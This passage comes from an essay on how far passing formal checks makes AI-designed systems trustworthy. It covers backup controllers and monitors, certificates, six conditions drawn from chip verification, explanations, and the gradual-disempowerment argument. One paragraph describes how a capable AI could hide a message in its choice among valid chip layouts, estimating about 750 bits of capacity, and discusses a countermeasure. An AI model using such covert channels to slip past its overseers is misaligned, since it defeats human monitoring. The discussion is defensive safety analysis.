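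Sometimes engineers can avoid proving anything about the network. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which a simple backup controller takes over before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Suppose a neural network drives a vehicle towards a wall at 15 metres per second, and the backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The backup needs this much room to stop:

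15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

If a monitor checks every half-second and the vehicle can't speed up, it travels 7.5 metres between checks. At 32 metres from the wall, the network can keep control, because 24.5 metres will be left at the next check. At 24.5 metres, the backup must take over, because waiting for another check would leave only 17 metres. Nobody has to understand the network for this to work, but on ice, where the brakes might manage only 2 metres per second squared, the vehicle would need about 56 metres to stop and would hit the wall.

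Ammann suggests another method for controllers too complicated for a direct proof, in which an AI finds a certificate that a simple program can check. Suppose a controller keeps each error to at most 0.8 times the previous one, plus 1 for outside disturbances. If the error starts at 5 or less, the next is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5, so the error never exceeds 5. For a power grid, the certificate might be a neural network, and checking it would be far harder than doing this arithmetic.

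### Six conditions that make a pass worth trusting

Chip designers can rely on checks so heavily because several favourable conditions hold at once:

| Condition | How chips meet it | What weakens without it |
|---|---|---|
| People can write the requirements down | Spacing rules, clock periods and RTL are exact | A pass may leave out what matters most |
| Experience has tested the model | Factories have measured many manufactured chips | A valid proof may make a false prediction |
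| People can afford the check | Most checks finish within hours or days | People check samples or skip the check |
| The checker is independent of the designer | A placer can't edit the rule deck or the tools | The same mistake, or a deliberate trick, can pass |
| Failures appear before they do wide harm | Engineers test the first chips before selling millions | Nobody can learn from a failure in time |
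| A second-best design is acceptable | A chip that meets its targets is useful even if a better one exists | A pass doesn't answer the question people care about |

Chips don't meet these conditions perfectly. Intel found Cougar Point's fault only after the chip was on sale, though the damage was mainly financial. The models for a new manufacturing process are also based on much less experience than those for an old one.

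The second and fifth conditions depend on each other. Factories improve their models partly by studying failures, and they can do this because they can survive a bad batch of chips. If an AI system's first failure could be catastrophic, the model used to check it would have to be right before there were any failures to study. Engineers could try a grid controller on a small, isolated network first, but it is hard to see an equivalent for a system that acts across the whole internet.

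Medical treatment is a useful contrast for the last condition. A drug may meet every safety requirement and still be the wrong choice for a patient if another works twice as well. Doctors then need to compare the two drugs, and meeting the safety requirements doesn't provide that comparison.

A capable AI could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable designs, which creates a security problem. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes asking for proof that an answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or withhold it. This wouldn't work for macro placement, because many layouts can be acceptable. If 133 macros of the same size could go in 133 slots in any order, the order alone could carry about 750 bits, enough for about 90 characters.

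### What an explanation adds

Engineers know a lot about how an AlphaChip layout works, since they can follow every wire and calculate every delay. They don't know why the placer put a macro in one spot and not another, but for many purposes they don't need to.

Modifying a layout is harder. If a customer wants one memory to be 20% larger, an engineer who knows that its neighbour is there to keep a power line straight knows what not to disturb. Without knowing the reasons for the placement, the engineer would have to try a change and see what fails, or run the placer again. This is tolerable for a chip when a new placement takes six hours, but it would be much worse for a bridge already in use.

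To use a chip outside the conditions it was tested in, people need to know how the design works more than why its maker chose it. Suppose a chip passed at temperatures up to 100 °C and a customer wants to run it at 150 °C. An engineer who knows which transistors leak more current when hot can reasonably guess what will fail first, then test it. Nobody could do this with confidence for Thompson's evolved circuit, because nobody fully knew how it worked.

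Explanations are probably most useful for noticing missing requirements. No rule required every transistor in Cougar Point to have a purpose, but an engineer who had asked what the leftover one was for might have removed it before it caused trouble. A learned placer can't explain its placements, so people have to find missing requirements some other way.

Explanations also help people judge claims that one design method is better than another. Markov suggests that AlphaChip's coarse grid spreads small macros too far apart. If so, AlphaChip should do worse on blocks with many small macros, and anyone can test that. Good results on Google's blocks alone give little idea of how well a method will do on others.

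An explanation can be wrong, though, and a fluent one may make people less careful. Colwell, for example, blames the Pentium bug on a faulty proof. An AI that gives reasons for its designs would be more useful than one that doesn't, but people would still have to check the reasons and the designs.

### Passing checks and keeping control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) is about a much larger loss of control. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, people could lose influence little by little, without any AI seizing power. Losses in one area could speed up losses in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law. The result might be irreversible.

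People could gradually lose their say over what specifications require even if every AI-made chip and program met its specification. The six conditions therefore don't address Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because they concern whether a design is safe to use, not who decides what it is for.

Chip practice doesn't confirm the argument either. People still choose the clock targets, factories control the rule decks, and human experts can still place macros better than AlphaChip did in several published comparisons. A company that disliked its learned placer could stop using it. This shows that people can keep control while a machine makes one narrow set of unexplained choices, but it is little evidence of what would happen if machines also chose the products, wrote the requirements and ran the companies.

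Loss of skill may link the two. If engineers stopped placing macros themselves, fewer of them might be able to spot a missing requirement or work without the placer. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing teams that have used learned placers for years with teams that haven't.

Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, raises a related concern in ARIA's programme. She expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to examine those carefully. She wants research into how the groups affected by a system could agree on what it must and mustn't do. Even an agreed specification would protect those groups only if the system's owners had to follow it.
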